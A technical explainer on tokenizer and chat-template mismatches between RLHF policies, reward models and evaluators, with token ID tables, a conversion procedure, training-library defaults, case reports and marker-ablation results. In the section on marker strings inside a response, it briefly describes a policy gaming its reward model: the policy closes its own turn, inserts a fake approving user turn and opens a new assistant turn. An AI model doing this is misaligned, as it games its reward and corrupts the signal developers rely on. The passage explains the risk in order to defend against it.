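# Tokenizer and chat-template mismatches between policy, reward model and evaluator

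## How a conversation becomes the tokens that each model reads

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on scores instead of example answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. A reward model scores the response, and the training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Afterwards, an evaluator measures the finished policy. The evaluator may be a benchmark program, a second language model acting as judge, or another reward model. The same conversation therefore passes through several components, often from different organisations.

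A language model reads a conversation as a sequence of integers, called token IDs, each of which stands for a short piece of text or a structural mark such as the end of a turn. The conversion to token IDs differs from model to model, and each model learned from one version of it, called its native format. A format mismatch occurs when a component receives input in a format other than its native one, or when someone compares results that came from different formats. A mismatch can change a score, and the program usually finishes without an error message.

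### From messages to a string

Programs store a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which is "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for background instructions. For example, a list might contain a user message with the content "What's 2+2?" and an assistant message with the content "4". The list is the same whichever model will read it.

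A chat template converts this list into a single string in the format a given model was trained on. It is usually a short program that ships with the model's tokenizer. Templates can differ even between models with the same base model. For example, Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One encloses each user message between a pair of instruction marks, and the other puts a role mark before every message. The guide warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong marks.

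Qwen's *Key Concepts*, for example, describes the format used by Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Every turn consists of an opening marker, the role name, a newline, the content and a closing marker. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the format used by Llama 3, part of Meta's Llama family. The whole input begins with a start marker, often abbreviated BOS for "beginning of sequence". Each turn then has a header, with the role name between two header markers and two newlines after it, followed by the content and an end-of-turn marker. The newlines are part of both formats.

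The markers are special tokens, which mark structure and carry no ordinary content. In the string, a marker looks like a word in angle brackets, but the tokenizer maps the whole marker to one reserved ID.

When the policy has yet to answer, the message list ends with the user's message, and the template can add a generation prompt, which opens an empty assistant turn. The model's next token is then the first token of its reply. Hugging Face notes that without this prompt, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Some formats have no text that opens an assistant turn, so the setting that adds the prompt has no effect.

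### From the string to token IDs

A tokenizer turns text into token IDs (encoding) and IDs back into text (decoding). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and an ID is a token's position in it. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the full Qwen2.5 sequence for the exchange above. The table sets it beside the same exchange in the Llama 3 format. Most of the Llama IDs also appear in stickshift's *Transformer Teardown* (2024), a blog post that traces a prompt through Llama 3.1.

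| Part of the input | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | none | 128000 |
| System turn | 151644, 8948, 198, then 16 tokens of text, then 151645, 198 | none |
| Header of the user's turn | 151644, 872, 198 | 128006, 882, 128007, 271 |
| "What's 2+2?" | 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30 | 3923, 596, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30 |
| End of the user's turn | 151645, 198 | 128009 |
| Header of the assistant's turn (the generation prompt, if the input stops here) | 151644, 77091, 198 | 128006, 78191, 128007, 271 |
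| "4." | 19, 13 | 19, 13 |
| End of the assistant's turn | 151645, 198 | 128009 |
| Total tokens | 40 | 20 |

The question and the answer take up nine tokens in each format. Everything else comes from the template.

The last row before the total can cause a mismatch. Qwen2.5's template writes a newline (198) after every end marker, including the final one. The policy stops after producing the end marker, so the reply it samples is 19, 13, 151645, with no newline. Joining the prompt to the sampled reply therefore gives 39 tokens, while rendering the finished conversation through the template gives 40. Llama 3's format has no newline there, so both methods give 20.

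### The system prompt that nobody wrote

In the Qwen column, 21 of the 40 tokens come from a system turn that is not in the message list. Its text is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." This is a default system prompt, which a template inserts when the conversation has no system message.

The Qwen2.5 template checks only whether the first message has the system role. If it does, that message's content replaces the default system prompt. An empty system message therefore produces an empty system turn, which is a different input from both the default prompt and no system turn. Someone who reports using "no system prompt" with Qwen2.5 could mean any of the three.

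Qwen3 and the reasoning model QwQ have no default system message, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). Llama 3 adds nothing if the optional system message is missing. In the example prompt in Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the system turn opens with lines for the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date. If the software fills in the real date, the same conversation produces different tokens on different days. Google's Gemma 2 template raises an error if the conversation includes a system message.

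So a pipeline can send the same two messages to a Qwen2.5 policy and a Llama 3 reward model but give only the policy an additional instruction. This hardly matters for an arithmetic question. It matters more for a question such as "Who are you?", because the default text supplies the answer and the reward model cannot check that answer without the text.

### Why text and IDs do not correspond one to one

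Qwen and Llama 3 both use byte pair encoding. In Qwen's description, the vocabulary starts from single bytes, and the most frequent neighbouring pairs merge into longer tokens until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The vocabulary keeps the shorter tokens alongside the longer ones, so the same string can be split in several ways. In Qwen's vocabulary, "What" is the single token 3838, but the four single-letter tokens 54, 71, 64, 83 decode to the same word.

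A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way. A policy samples one token at a time, so although it usually produces the tokenizer's split, it occasionally writes "hello" as "he" plus "llo". Decoding that reply and encoding it again gives different token IDs from the ones the policy sampled. If the trainer uses the new IDs, it computes its update on tokens the policy didn't sample.

The same ID can also stand for different text in different vocabularies. In an example in OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, ID 382 is " is" (with the leading space), while in Llama 3 it is a full stop followed by two newlines. In the table above, "What" is 3838 for Qwen and 3923 for Llama, and the role name "user" is 872 and 882, but the digits, the plus sign and the punctuation have identical IDs because both vocabularies number the single characters in the same order. Decoding Qwen's IDs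 with Llama's tokenizer would therefore garble the words but not the arithmetic, so a quick test on sums could miss the fault.

### What each component does with its input

The policy and the reward model begin the same way. Each ID is a row number in the embedding table, a table of learned vectors. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that stickshift examines, this table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The model looks up one row per token and passes the vectors through its layers. In these models, each position can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

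The policy uses the result at the last position to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it and repeats until the policy produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The program has to check for the end marker that the policy uses. Qwen explains that its models close a turn with a specific token, while most software checks for a general end-of-sequence token, so Qwen's configuration makes the two the same.

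A scalar reward model produces a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training from human feedback, describes the most common construction, which adds one linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the vector h at one position into a score, r = w·h + b. That position is normally the last one that holds a real token. Programs process conversations in batches and pad the shorter ones with extra tokens, and the attention mask, a list of ones and zeros, marks which positions are real. Lambert's code finds the last real position by summing the mask and subtracting one.

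For the Qwen example, this rule gives position 39, counting from zero, which holds the trailing newline. If the program joins the prompt to the sampled reply instead, the rule gives position 38, which holds the end marker. Either position can work if the reward model learned to score from that token. The rule also assumes that the padding comes after the text. If a program pads the 40 tokens to 64 by putting the padding in front, position 39 falls on the word "a" in "You are a helpful assistant", inside the default system prompt. The reward model still returns a score, but that score cannot depend on the question or the answer.

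That number has no natural scale. Reward models of this kind learn from pairs of responses in which a person or a model preferred one to the other. Training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 3.1 is high or low only relative to other scores from the same model, so someone who sees 3.1 can't tell from that number alone that the native format would have given 4.6.

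A judge model is an ordinary chat model with its own tokenizer and template. The program writes a request, such as a question about which of two responses is better, and pastes the policy's conversation into it as content. The judge outputs its verdict as text, which the program searches for a grade or a letter. Formatting errors can come from the judge's own template or from leftovers of the policy's template in the pasted conversation. If the search finds no verdict, the program needs a fallback, perhaps a tie, a zero or a second attempt, and the choice affects the average score.

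Rule-based rewards are computed by a program instead of a model. The program decodes the policy's tokens and looks for a pattern, such as a number inside a box or after the words "the answer is". A strict comparison with "4" fails if the decoded text is "4.", and a strict comparison with "4." fails if the decoder leaves the end marker in the text.

### The kinds of mismatch

Most of the faults that arise between these components fall under five headings.

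- Wrong vocabulary. A program passes IDs from one model's tokenizer to a model that uses another.

- Missing or altered template. The program sends bare text, or uses a template close to the native one but not equal to it. heheda, in *Different tokenization result to llama-model reference implementation*, a post on a model's discussion page, compared Meta's own code for a Llama 3.2 vision model with the template on Hugging Face. For one short request Meta's code gave 17 tokens and the Hugging Face version 24. The seven extra tokens were stray runs of spaces, and the word "Describe" had changed its ID because a space now came before it. Meta's staff corrected the template. Format versions can also differ by very little on purpose: in Mistral AI's *Tokenization* the first and second versions of the chat format differ only in single spaces.

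- Missing or doubled special token. Many tokenizers add a start marker by default. If a program first renders the conversation to a string, which already contains the marker, and then encodes the string with the default setting, a Llama 3 input begins 128000, 128000. The same code does no harm with Qwen2.5, which has no start marker. The opposite error comes from encoding the bare message text; PyTorch provides one function for Llama 3 that encodes text and a separate one that adds the special tokens around each message.

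- Different system prompt. One component receives a default, a date or an instruction that another does not.

- Removed reasoning or history. Qwen3's template keeps the model's written reasoning after the latest genuine user message and deletes it from earlier turns. A policy may thus have produced an answer with its reasoning in view, while the reward model scores the conversation without it. Programs that shorten long conversations to save space have a similar effect.

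Template and tokenizer mismatches can combine. Copying a Qwen template onto a Llama tokenizer, for instance, produces strings with Qwen's markers, but Llama's vocabulary has no reserved IDs for them, so the tokenizer splits them into ordinary fragments. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* therefore documents a function that copies the template, adds the missing tokens, sets the matching end marker and enlarges the embedding table. The new embedding rows still need training before the model can interpret the added tokens.

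### Why most mismatches raise no error

An embedding lookup fails only when the ID has no row. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 rows, so a Llama reward model stops with an error when it receives Qwen2.5's turn-opening marker, 151644. A Qwen reward model would accept all of Llama's markers and treat them as pieces of words, because Qwen's first 151,643 IDs are ordinary text and Llama's markers, such as its start marker, 128000, fall in that range. Removing Qwen's markers before passing the IDs to a Llama reward model does not help, because every other ID in the Qwen column of the table is small enough for Llama to accept.

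Faults in the text are harder still to catch automatically. A byte-level tokenizer can encode any text, so it accepts text with a foreign marker, a stray space or a missing header as readily as correct input, and the model computes a result from the embedding rows it looks up. Some templates check their input; Gemma 2's, for example, rejects a system message. But these checks cover only the message list, not the string or token IDs that a later program makes from it.

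## Handing a policy's response to a reward model that uses another format

A reward model will score almost any input, so the program that calls it has to convert the conversation from the policy's format to the reward model's. The message list is safe to pass between the two because every chat template takes messages as input, whereas token IDs are specific to one vocabulary and a rendered string is specific to one template.

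### The procedure

Suppose a Qwen2.5 policy has answered "What's 2+2?" with the tokens 19, 13, 151645, and a reward model built on Llama 3 has to score the response. Converting the response to the reward model's format takes eight steps.

1. Take the original messages. The program needs the list as it stood before the policy's template rendered it, which here is a single user message. A program that decodes the whole 39-token sequence instead also gets Qwen's default system prompt. If it drops the special tokens while decoding, the role names remain as ordinary words, so the text begins with "system" and then "You are Qwen". The reward model would score a conversation in which the user seems to have typed all of this.

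2. Decode only the response, with the policy's tokenizer. Without this step, the reward model would read the policy's IDs as other text or stop with an error. The program should keep the sampled IDs too. As Hugging Face explains, a trainer that encodes the whole conversation again at the end no longer knows which tokens the policy wrote.

3. Remove the policy's own markers. The decoded response is "4." followed by Qwen's end marker. If the marker stays, the reward model scores an answer that ends in stray symbols. The most exact method is to drop the last ID before decoding if it is an end marker. Many programs use a decoding option that skips every special token. That is simpler, but it can also remove the marks around reasoning or tool calls if the tokenizer registers them as special.

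4. Rebuild the message list by adding the response as an assistant message. The program should add it to a copy. If it samples several responses to one prompt and adds each to the same list, the second response lands after the first, and the reward model scores a conversation with two answers.

5. Apply the reward model's template. Without it, the reward model gets bare text and can't tell the question from the answer. The generation prompt should be off. Otherwise an empty assistant header follows the answer, and a scalar reward model reads its score from the end of that header.

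6. Encode the string with the reward model's tokenizer. In the example, this gives the 20 tokens of the Llama 3 column. To avoid a doubled start marker, Hugging Face advises setting `add_special_tokens` to False at this point, or rendering and encoding in one call, which is usually safer. If the program sends the string to a separate server, the server does the encoding and needs the same setting.

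7. Check the length. The same text can take more tokens in the second vocabulary, and the second template may add more of its own. Cutting the excess from the right removes the end marker and the conclusion of the answer. Cutting from the left removes the start marker and perhaps the question. It is better to drop whole early messages and render again, or to flag the response as too long to score.

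8. Score the sequence at its last real token. Many programs pad a policy's prompts on the left, because generation continues from the right-hand end. If the scoring code expects padding on the right, reusing that setting moves the score to the wrong position.

If the policy and reward model have the same tokenizer and template, the program can pass the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model. Even then, the input to a Qwen2.5 reward model would lack the final newline of the model's native format.

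### What the reward model should see

The message list in step 4 doesn't have to contain everything the policy read or wrote. What to include depends on the information the reward model needs to score the response and the kinds of input it was trained on.

A system message written for the task usually belongs in the message list for the reward model. Without an instruction to answer in French, for example, a French reply to an English question looks like a mistake. Leaving the system message out makes more sense if the reward model was trained on conversations without them. Some templates, such as Gemma 2's, don't accept system messages, but the program can move the instruction into the first user message. The policy's default system prompt was never in the original list, so it doesn't need to be removed, though the reward model's template may still insert its own default.

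Earlier turns matter when the response depends on them. For example, "Yes, the second one" is impossible to judge without the question before it. But a long history may exceed the reward model's length limit, and a reward model trained on single exchanges may be less reliable on long conversations.

Deciding whether to keep or remove reasoning is harder. Reasoning models write their working between opening and closing "think" tags and then give the answer. Removing this block leaves what a user would normally read, which is probably closer to the reward model's training data. Keeping it allows the reward model to give a lower score to a correct answer that rests on faulty working. But it also makes the input much longer, and training then rewards the policy for working that scores well, whether or not that working led to the answer.

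The program should keep or remove the reasoning before it applies the reward model's template. Otherwise, the template determines whether the reasoning stays. Hugging Face provides patched training templates that always include the reasoning block, so a reward model's stock template may drop reasoning that the policy's template kept.

Tool calls can disappear even earlier. Mintlify's *chat template utils*, which documents helper functions for the training library TRL, includes an example where a model's entire reply is a call to a multiplication function. The parser returns an assistant message with empty content and puts the call in a separate field. A program that copies only the content gives the reward model an empty answer.

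If the reward model's template supports tools, the program can pass the separate field along with the tool's result. But templates accept tool calls in different forms. The original DeepSeek-V3 template, for example, crashes if the arguments arrive as a dictionary, according to Hugging Face. For a reward model without tool support, the program can write the call and its result into the message as plain text, though the model may never have learned to judge such text.

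### Responses that hit the length limit

TRL cuts off a response at 256 tokens unless the user changes the limit, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. A response that reaches the limit has no end marker, but step 5 adds one because the template closes every turn. The reward model then receives a turn that is marked as complete, though its text may stop mid-sentence. The program should therefore record whether the policy produced an end marker before step 3 removes it.

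A broken-off response can be scored with its turn closed or left open. Closing the turn keeps the input in the reward model's native format, and the model may well give the incomplete answer a low score, though this isn't guaranteed. Leaving the turn open represents the response more accurately, but a scalar reward model then reads its score from a token it never learned to score from, which can change the result.

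Giving an overlong response a fixed penalty means the reward model doesn't have to score it. The penalty pushes the policy towards shorter responses, which helps if the policy rambles but hurts if the problem needs long working. Excluding the response from the update removes that pressure, but the policy then gets no training signal from the overlong response.

TRL includes responses cut off by the length limit in the update by default, but the setting `mask_truncated_completions` excludes them. A custom reward function can also return `None` for a response, which leaves that function out of the response's total reward. Hugging Face also documents a logged metric for the share of responses cut off. If that share is high, raising the limit is probably better than any rule for scoring the fragments.

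DeepSeek's chat template for its distilled models keeps only the text after the closing reasoning tag. If a response is cut off before that tag, the template removes nothing, and the unfinished reasoning stays in the message as if it were the answer.

### Marker strings inside a response

A response can spell out a special token as ordinary text. Suppose a user asks a Llama policy how Qwen's chat format works, and the response includes Qwen's end marker. In Llama's vocabulary the marker is several ordinary tokens, so step 3 leaves it in place. In step 6, a Qwen reward model's tokenizer maps the same characters to the reserved ID 151645. In the reward model's input, the turn therefore ends partway through the answer, and the rest of the answer belongs to no turn.

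The same thing can happen within one model family, because a policy can spell out its own marker in ordinary tokens. The spelled-out marker and the reserved token decode to the same text, and encoding that text produces the reserved ID in both cases.

A policy can also gain reward this way without giving a better answer. Its response could close its own turn, add a fake user turn such as "Perfect, thank you", and open another assistant turn. If such text raises the score, training makes the policy more likely to produce it.

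The most exact remedy is to encode the message content separately, with recognition of special tokens switched off, and join the result to the IDs of the template's markers. In the Transformers library, the tokenizer setting `split_special_tokens` switches off this recognition. The reward model then receives the policy's text unchanged, with none of it encoded as special tokens. This method takes more code, and the tokens at the join can differ from those the template normally produces. For example, a newline at the start of a response would normally merge with the newline at the end of the header.

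A program that can send only text to a reward model server may have to alter a marker string in the response, for instance by putting a space inside it. This keeps the reward model from reading the string as a marker, but it changes the answer and may make an answer about chat templates wrong. Deleting the string also changes the answer, and it creates a new marker if the deleted one sat between the two halves of another. Refusing to score the response, or giving it the lowest score, is simple and removes the policy's incentive to produce such strings. It does little harm unless the training prompts include questions about chat formats.

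A cheap test catches most cases. After encoding, the number of turn-closing IDs should equal the number of turns that the template wrote.

### What training libraries do by default

Three widely used training libraries handle the conversion in different ways.

verl's *Config Explanation* lists no active reward model by default, so a user who sets nothing gets a rule-based reward function. Once the user enables a reward model, the setting `input_tokenizer` points to the policy's tokenizer. The library then decodes the response and applies the reward model's template. Setting it to "null" turns the conversion off and passes the policy's IDs directly, which verl recommends only if the templates are the same.

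The related setting `return_raw_input_ids` supplies the prompt's IDs without the policy's template. It is off by default, although the documentation requires it when the two templates differ. The worker code for the conversion instead takes the prompt from the original message list, which `return_raw_chat` supplies. That setting is also off by default. A user with two different models should therefore check both settings and look at the first converted conversation, which the worker prints.

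The same worker code follows most of the procedure above. It decodes only the valid part of the response, applies the template without a generation prompt, encodes without extra special tokens and pads on the right. It removes the policy's end marker by searching the text, so it also deletes any copy quoted in the response. It does not remove other markers.

If the user sets no maximum length, the code limits the reward model's input to the padded length of the policy's sequence. With the default limits of 512 tokens for the prompt and 512 for the response, this is 1,024 tokens. The code cuts any excess from the right, so a long response can lose its conclusion and end marker because the reward model's tokenizer needs more tokens for the same text.

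verl's current default for computing rewards is a newer component. As Ding, in *Reward Loop*, describes it, the user of a scalar reward model supplies only its path, under a setting with a different name, and the library prepares the input. If a run has produced several output sequences, the scalar reward model gets only the last one. And if the user also supplies a custom reward function, the library calls that function and skips its built-in scoring with the reward model.

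A generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, always needs a custom function in which the user writes the prompt, calls the model and extracts the score. In Ding's example, the function converts the last paragraph of the verdict to a whole number and gives zero if this fails, so a verdict of "Score: 1" would get zero instead of one.

TRL keeps a separate tokenizer for each reward model in its `reward_processing_classes` setting. If the user leaves the setting empty, TRL loads the reward model's own tokenizer. This is the safest of the defaults, but it covers only scalar reward models. Hugging Face notes that TRL ignores the setting for custom reward functions. A custom function receives the prompts, the responses and the response's token IDs, and if it passes them to another model, it has to carry out the whole procedure itself.

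The third library, ms-swift, puts a plugin between the trainer and the reward model, according to Swift's *Reward Model*. The default plugin encodes a copy of the messages with the template it was given and uses the first output of the reward model's scoring layer. Users can replace it with their own plugin to add a system prompt for the reward model, select earlier turns or run a generative model. They can also run the reward model on separate hardware and call it from a reward function, which is faster for large models.

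A custom ms-swift plugin receives the messages and the dataset's other columns. In Swift's sample of this input, the question has the role "query" and the policy's response has the role "user". Plugin authors should print the real input first, because a template that treats the response as a user message would give the reward model the wrong conversation.

| Library | Setting | Default | What happens |
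|---|---|---|---|
| verl | `reward_model.enable` | False | No reward model runs |
| verl | `input_tokenizer` | The policy's tokenizer | An enabled reward model gets text in its own template |
| verl | `return_raw_input_ids` | False | The data loader omits the prompt IDs without a template |
| TRL | `reward_processing_classes` | None | TRL loads the reward model's own tokenizer |
| TRL | `mask_truncated_completions` | False | Cut-off responses count in the update |
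| ms-swift | `reward_model_plugin` | "default" | The plugin reads a number from the scoring layer |

### The Open-R1 format reward

Template faults can also break a rule-based reward. Open-R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, ran into this in February 2025. Its format reward required a response to put its reasoning inside think tags and its answer inside answer tags. Qwen and Llama models earned this reward almost immediately, but the distilled models, which were smaller models DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, did not. lewtun traced the difference to the chat template in *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*.

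DeepSeek's generation prompt already contains the opening think tag, so the policy's response starts inside the reasoning. For the question "What is 1+1?", the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated its reasoning, the closing tag and a solution with a boxed 2, but no opening tag. When lewtun rendered the finished conversation, the template also deleted everything up to and including the closing tag, so the solution came directly after the assistant's marker.

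lewtun first attributed the zero reward to this deletion, on the understanding that training rendered the responses again. A later comment in the discussion pointed to the TRL code, which applies the reward function to the response alone. On that account the deletion never came into play, and the missing opening tag was enough. Either fault makes the required pattern unreachable, and a reward that is zero for every response teaches the policy nothing. The answer tags were another obstacle, because the project's default system prompt asked for them and the distilled models didn't produce them naturally.

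The participants proposed several fixes:

- Add the opening tag to each response before checking it. The proposed function also dropped the requirement for answer tags. It leaves the policy's input unchanged, but because the function supplies the opening tag itself, any response with a closing tag at the end of a line passes.

- Override the template so that it shows the reasoning. This solves the deletion. Removing the opening tag from the generation prompt as well has a cost: according to one comment, the fine-tuned models then typically go back to the format of the instruction-tuned model they came from.

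- Put the opening tag in an unfinished assistant message and have the model continue it, with the setting `continue_final_message`. The comment that proposed this preferred it to changing the template. The tag is then part of the message, although DeepSeek's template would still delete the reasoning if a program rendered the finished message again.

- Drop the format reward. lewtun thought it was probably unnecessary for these models, since they already reason in a fixed format.

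The project eventually allowed users to set their own chat template, in pull request 349.

A format reward can also stay at zero for reasons other than the template. In the same discussion, another member of the project reported that SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct learned the format when training began with a warmup period, but its reward stayed at zero in a run without one. The pattern that checks the format can also be too strict. The sample format function in Hugging Face's documentation doesn't allow line breaks inside the tags, so it would reject the reasoning about 1+1 even with every tag in place.

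### Gemma's markers in a Llama run

In the Open-R1 case the policy wrote sensible answers that the reward function couldn't accept, but a template from the wrong model family can spoil the answers themselves, as happened in MaxText, Google's library for training language models on its own chips. MaxText's *Reinforcement Learning on single-host TPUs* gives Llama3.1-8b-Instruct as an example model to train on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and its training command sets no chat template.

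A user who ran the pipeline with Llama 3.1 reported to the project that the reward was 0.0 and the program raised no error. The default configuration loaded a template file with hardcoded Gemma turn markers. The policy processed these markers as ordinary text and repeated Gemma's turn-opening marker and the word "user" until it reached the length limit. The reward function found no answer in this output and gave zero.

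The reward function was working correctly, so changing it would not have helped. The user wrote a new template file with Llama's own markers, set `chat_template_path` to point to it, and trained the model successfully. The report proposed first adding a Llama file to the examples, and later taking the template from each model's tokenizer.

The second proposal is stronger, because a template in a separate file stays the same when someone changes the model. Tunix's *GRPO Demo*, which trains a Gemma 3 model on the same problems with another Google library, addresses this risk by warning that anyone who switches to a model such as Qwen2.5 may need to change the tokenizer and chat template.

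## How reward scores change when template markers are missing, doubled or wrong

In the Open-R1 and MaxText runs, users could tell that something was broken because every response received a reward of zero. With a scalar reward model, there is often no such obvious sign. Measuring the damage requires scoring the same responses twice, once in the native format and once with a single part changed.

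Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) made this comparison for seven reward models in *Poolwise*, removing the start marker, the end marker or both. They mainly study how well reward models select training data, and the marker test is one of several checks on the models' scores.

### How the marker test works

The responses come from the validation split of HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The split has 519 prompts with two rated responses each. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt, then under four other prompts drawn at random. The margin here is the average drop in score, measured in standard deviations of the scores that responses get under their own prompts.

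A margin of 3 means that a response's score falls by three standard deviations when the response is paired with an unrelated question, such as a pancake recipe with a question about tax. If the margin is 0, the score doesn't depend, on average, on which question the response is paired with.

This is an easy test for a working reward model. With normal input, the seven models scored a response highest under its own prompt in 88 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five prompts. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, the match between response and prompt was the largest component, 4 to 18 times the effect of the response itself. Rewording a prompt changed scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average.

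The margin differs from preference accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, which is how often the model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt the higher score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained some reward models of their own on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The models trained only on a 1 for the preferred response and a 0 for the other had a preference accuracy of 0.753, no worse than the 0.745 and 0.748 of the two main training methods. But their margin was 1.95, against 2.75 for models trained on the full ratings. A lower margin therefore doesn't show whether, or by how much, preference accuracy has fallen.

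### Scores without the end marker

The table gives the margins from the marker test.

| Reward model | Normal input | No start marker | No end marker | Neither marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2.77 | 2.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.21 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.64 | 3.77 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 3.54 | 2.22 | 2.03 |
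| Tulu-3-8B | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 3.33 |

Without the end marker, the first four models lose between 81 and 96 percent of their margin. The smallest model's margin falls to 0.10, so its score hardly depends on the question. Skywork-Llama loses 38 percent and Tulu-3 about half. These drops are much larger than the sampling error. The 95 percent interval for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B's drop, for example, runs from 2.58 to 2.72.

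Removing the end marker probably didn't change DPA-Mistral's input, so the fact that the model seemed unaffected is no evidence that a reward model can tolerate a missing end marker. The appendix of *Poolwise* counts five of the six larger models as having this marker, which it calls the "end-of-sequence marker". DPA-Mistral, the exception, reads conversations in a fixed string template that apparently has no such marker.

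For the Llama-based models, the end marker is presumably token 128009, the end-of-turn token that closes the assistant's answer. The start marker is less clear for the two Qwen3 models. Qwen2.5's format has no start marker, and if Qwen3's doesn't either, there was nothing to remove. But the smaller Qwen3 model's margin changed slightly, from 2.77 to 2.79, so the test may have removed the marker that opens the first turn.

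Neither the base model nor the training method predicts the size of the loss. Four of the models in the table are based on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, and their losses range from 38 to 91 percent. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B was trained on pairs of responses, while ArmoRM and URM were trained on ratings, but all three lose most of their margin. Anyone using a different reward model would have to run the test on it.

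Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. Without the end marker, this share rose from 0.34 to 0.57 for URM and fell from 0.53 to 0.41 for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B. For the other models, the change was small or too uncertain to interpret. A missing marker can therefore change how scores compare across prompts.

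### Why the last token matters so much

This is probably because the score normally comes from the last real token. In the Llama 3 example from the first section, that token is the end marker. Without it, the last token is the full stop after "4", so the formula r = w·h + b uses the full stop's vector h, with the same w and b.

The vector at the full stop could in principle represent whether the answer fits the question, because the full stop comes after both. But training adjusted w and b to vectors at the end marker, and it adjusted the model's other layers to form the judgement there. At a full stop, the base model had learned to predict what comes next. Skywork-Llama's remaining margin of 2.22 suggests that in some models a vector before the end marker can still contain much of the judgement.

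The explanation is less certain for the Qwen models. Qwen2.5's template writes a newline after the end marker, and Qwen3's may do the same. If the test removed the end marker but kept that newline, the score still came from the newline, and the loss came from the missing marker.

Developers can change where in the sequence a reward model's score is read. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a standard reward model outputs its score only at the end-of-sequence token. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use several tools, describes a reward model that instead has a dedicated reward token after the response, followed by an end-of-sequence token. The training loss uses only the output at the reward token, but the layer that computes the score produces a number at every token. A program that reads the last position as usual would get a number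 that training never compared with a label.

Several common errors leave the input without the reward model's end marker, as the deletion in *Poolwise* did. A program may strip the policy's end marker without adding the reward model's own, send text with no template markers, or cut an overlong input from the right. Truncating a response also removes some of its text. The *Poolwise* test kept the answers whole, so it measured only the effect of the missing marker.

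The results in the table also suggest that when a response hits the length limit and the program leaves its turn open, the score may be a poor measure of the response's quality. That is a reason to give such responses a fixed penalty or exclude them from the update.

### Missing and doubled start markers

Removing the start marker changed the margins by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and ArmoRM's margin rose. This fits the same explanation, since the question, the answer and the end marker remain, and the score still comes from the same token as in training.

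The effects of the two markers are not additive. ArmoRM's margin is 0.68 without the end marker and 1.02 without either marker, while Skywork-Llama's is 2.22 without the end marker and 2.03 without either. For both models, the missing end marker accounts for most of the drop in margin.

A reply from RLHFlow, a project that publishes reward models, also suggests a small effect. In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, ZhaofengWu pointed out that the tokenizer for RLHFlow's LLaMA3-SFT model doesn't add a start marker, although the one for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 does. RLHFlow explained that Meta had corrected its tokenizer twice after the project had started, and that RLHFlow had adopted only the first correction. It therefore trained the model without the marker and also deletes the marker when running its reward model. RLHFlow put the effect on reward-model accuracy at less than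 1 percent.

This figure concerns accuracy, so it fills part of the gap left by *Poolwise*, but it comes from an informal remark. It could refer to a format mismatch, where the model's input in use differs from its input in training, or to a model trained and used without the marker, which involves no mismatch.

The exchange also shows that a model's native format may differ from the official format of its family. For the user message "test", RLHFlow's template gives the token IDs 128006, 882, 128007, 198, 1985, 128009, 198. Meta's format would start with 128000, have two newlines (271) after the header instead of one (198), and end at 128009. Changing the input to match Meta's documentation would introduce three differences from what the model learned, one of which, the missing final newline, would move the score to another token.

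irvingjr, in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, traced a doubled start marker to a program that encoded the string from a DeepSeek-style template with `add_special_tokens` set to True. irvingjr reported that TRL's trainer for supervised fine-tuning used the same setting, and proposed that the tokenizer should stop adding the marker by default. That would protect everyone who uses the template, but anyone who encodes bare text would then get no start marker at all.

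Reward models can also receive a duplicate beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In the sample code for its Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 reward models, Skywork applies the chat template and tokenizes the conversation in one call, but reminds users to remove the duplicate if they do these in separate steps.

Neither irvingjr nor Skywork reports how much a doubled marker changes a score. The effect is probably closer to that of a missing start marker than a missing end marker, because the text and the final token stay the same. This is a guess, because *Poolwise* only removed markers.

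Even a small effect can matter when responses are close in quality. Skywork's sample compares a correct and an incorrect answer to an arithmetic problem, which the 8-billion-parameter model scores 13.6875 and −9.1875. A start marker could not plausibly reverse a gap of almost 23 points. In training, however, the reward model often compares several responses from the same policy to the same prompt, and their scores may be much closer.

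### Missing conversation history

A reward model can also receive correctly formatted input that is missing part of the conversation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 14 reward models and three chat models acting as judges, using the 163 HelpSteer2 validation prompts that have more than one turn.

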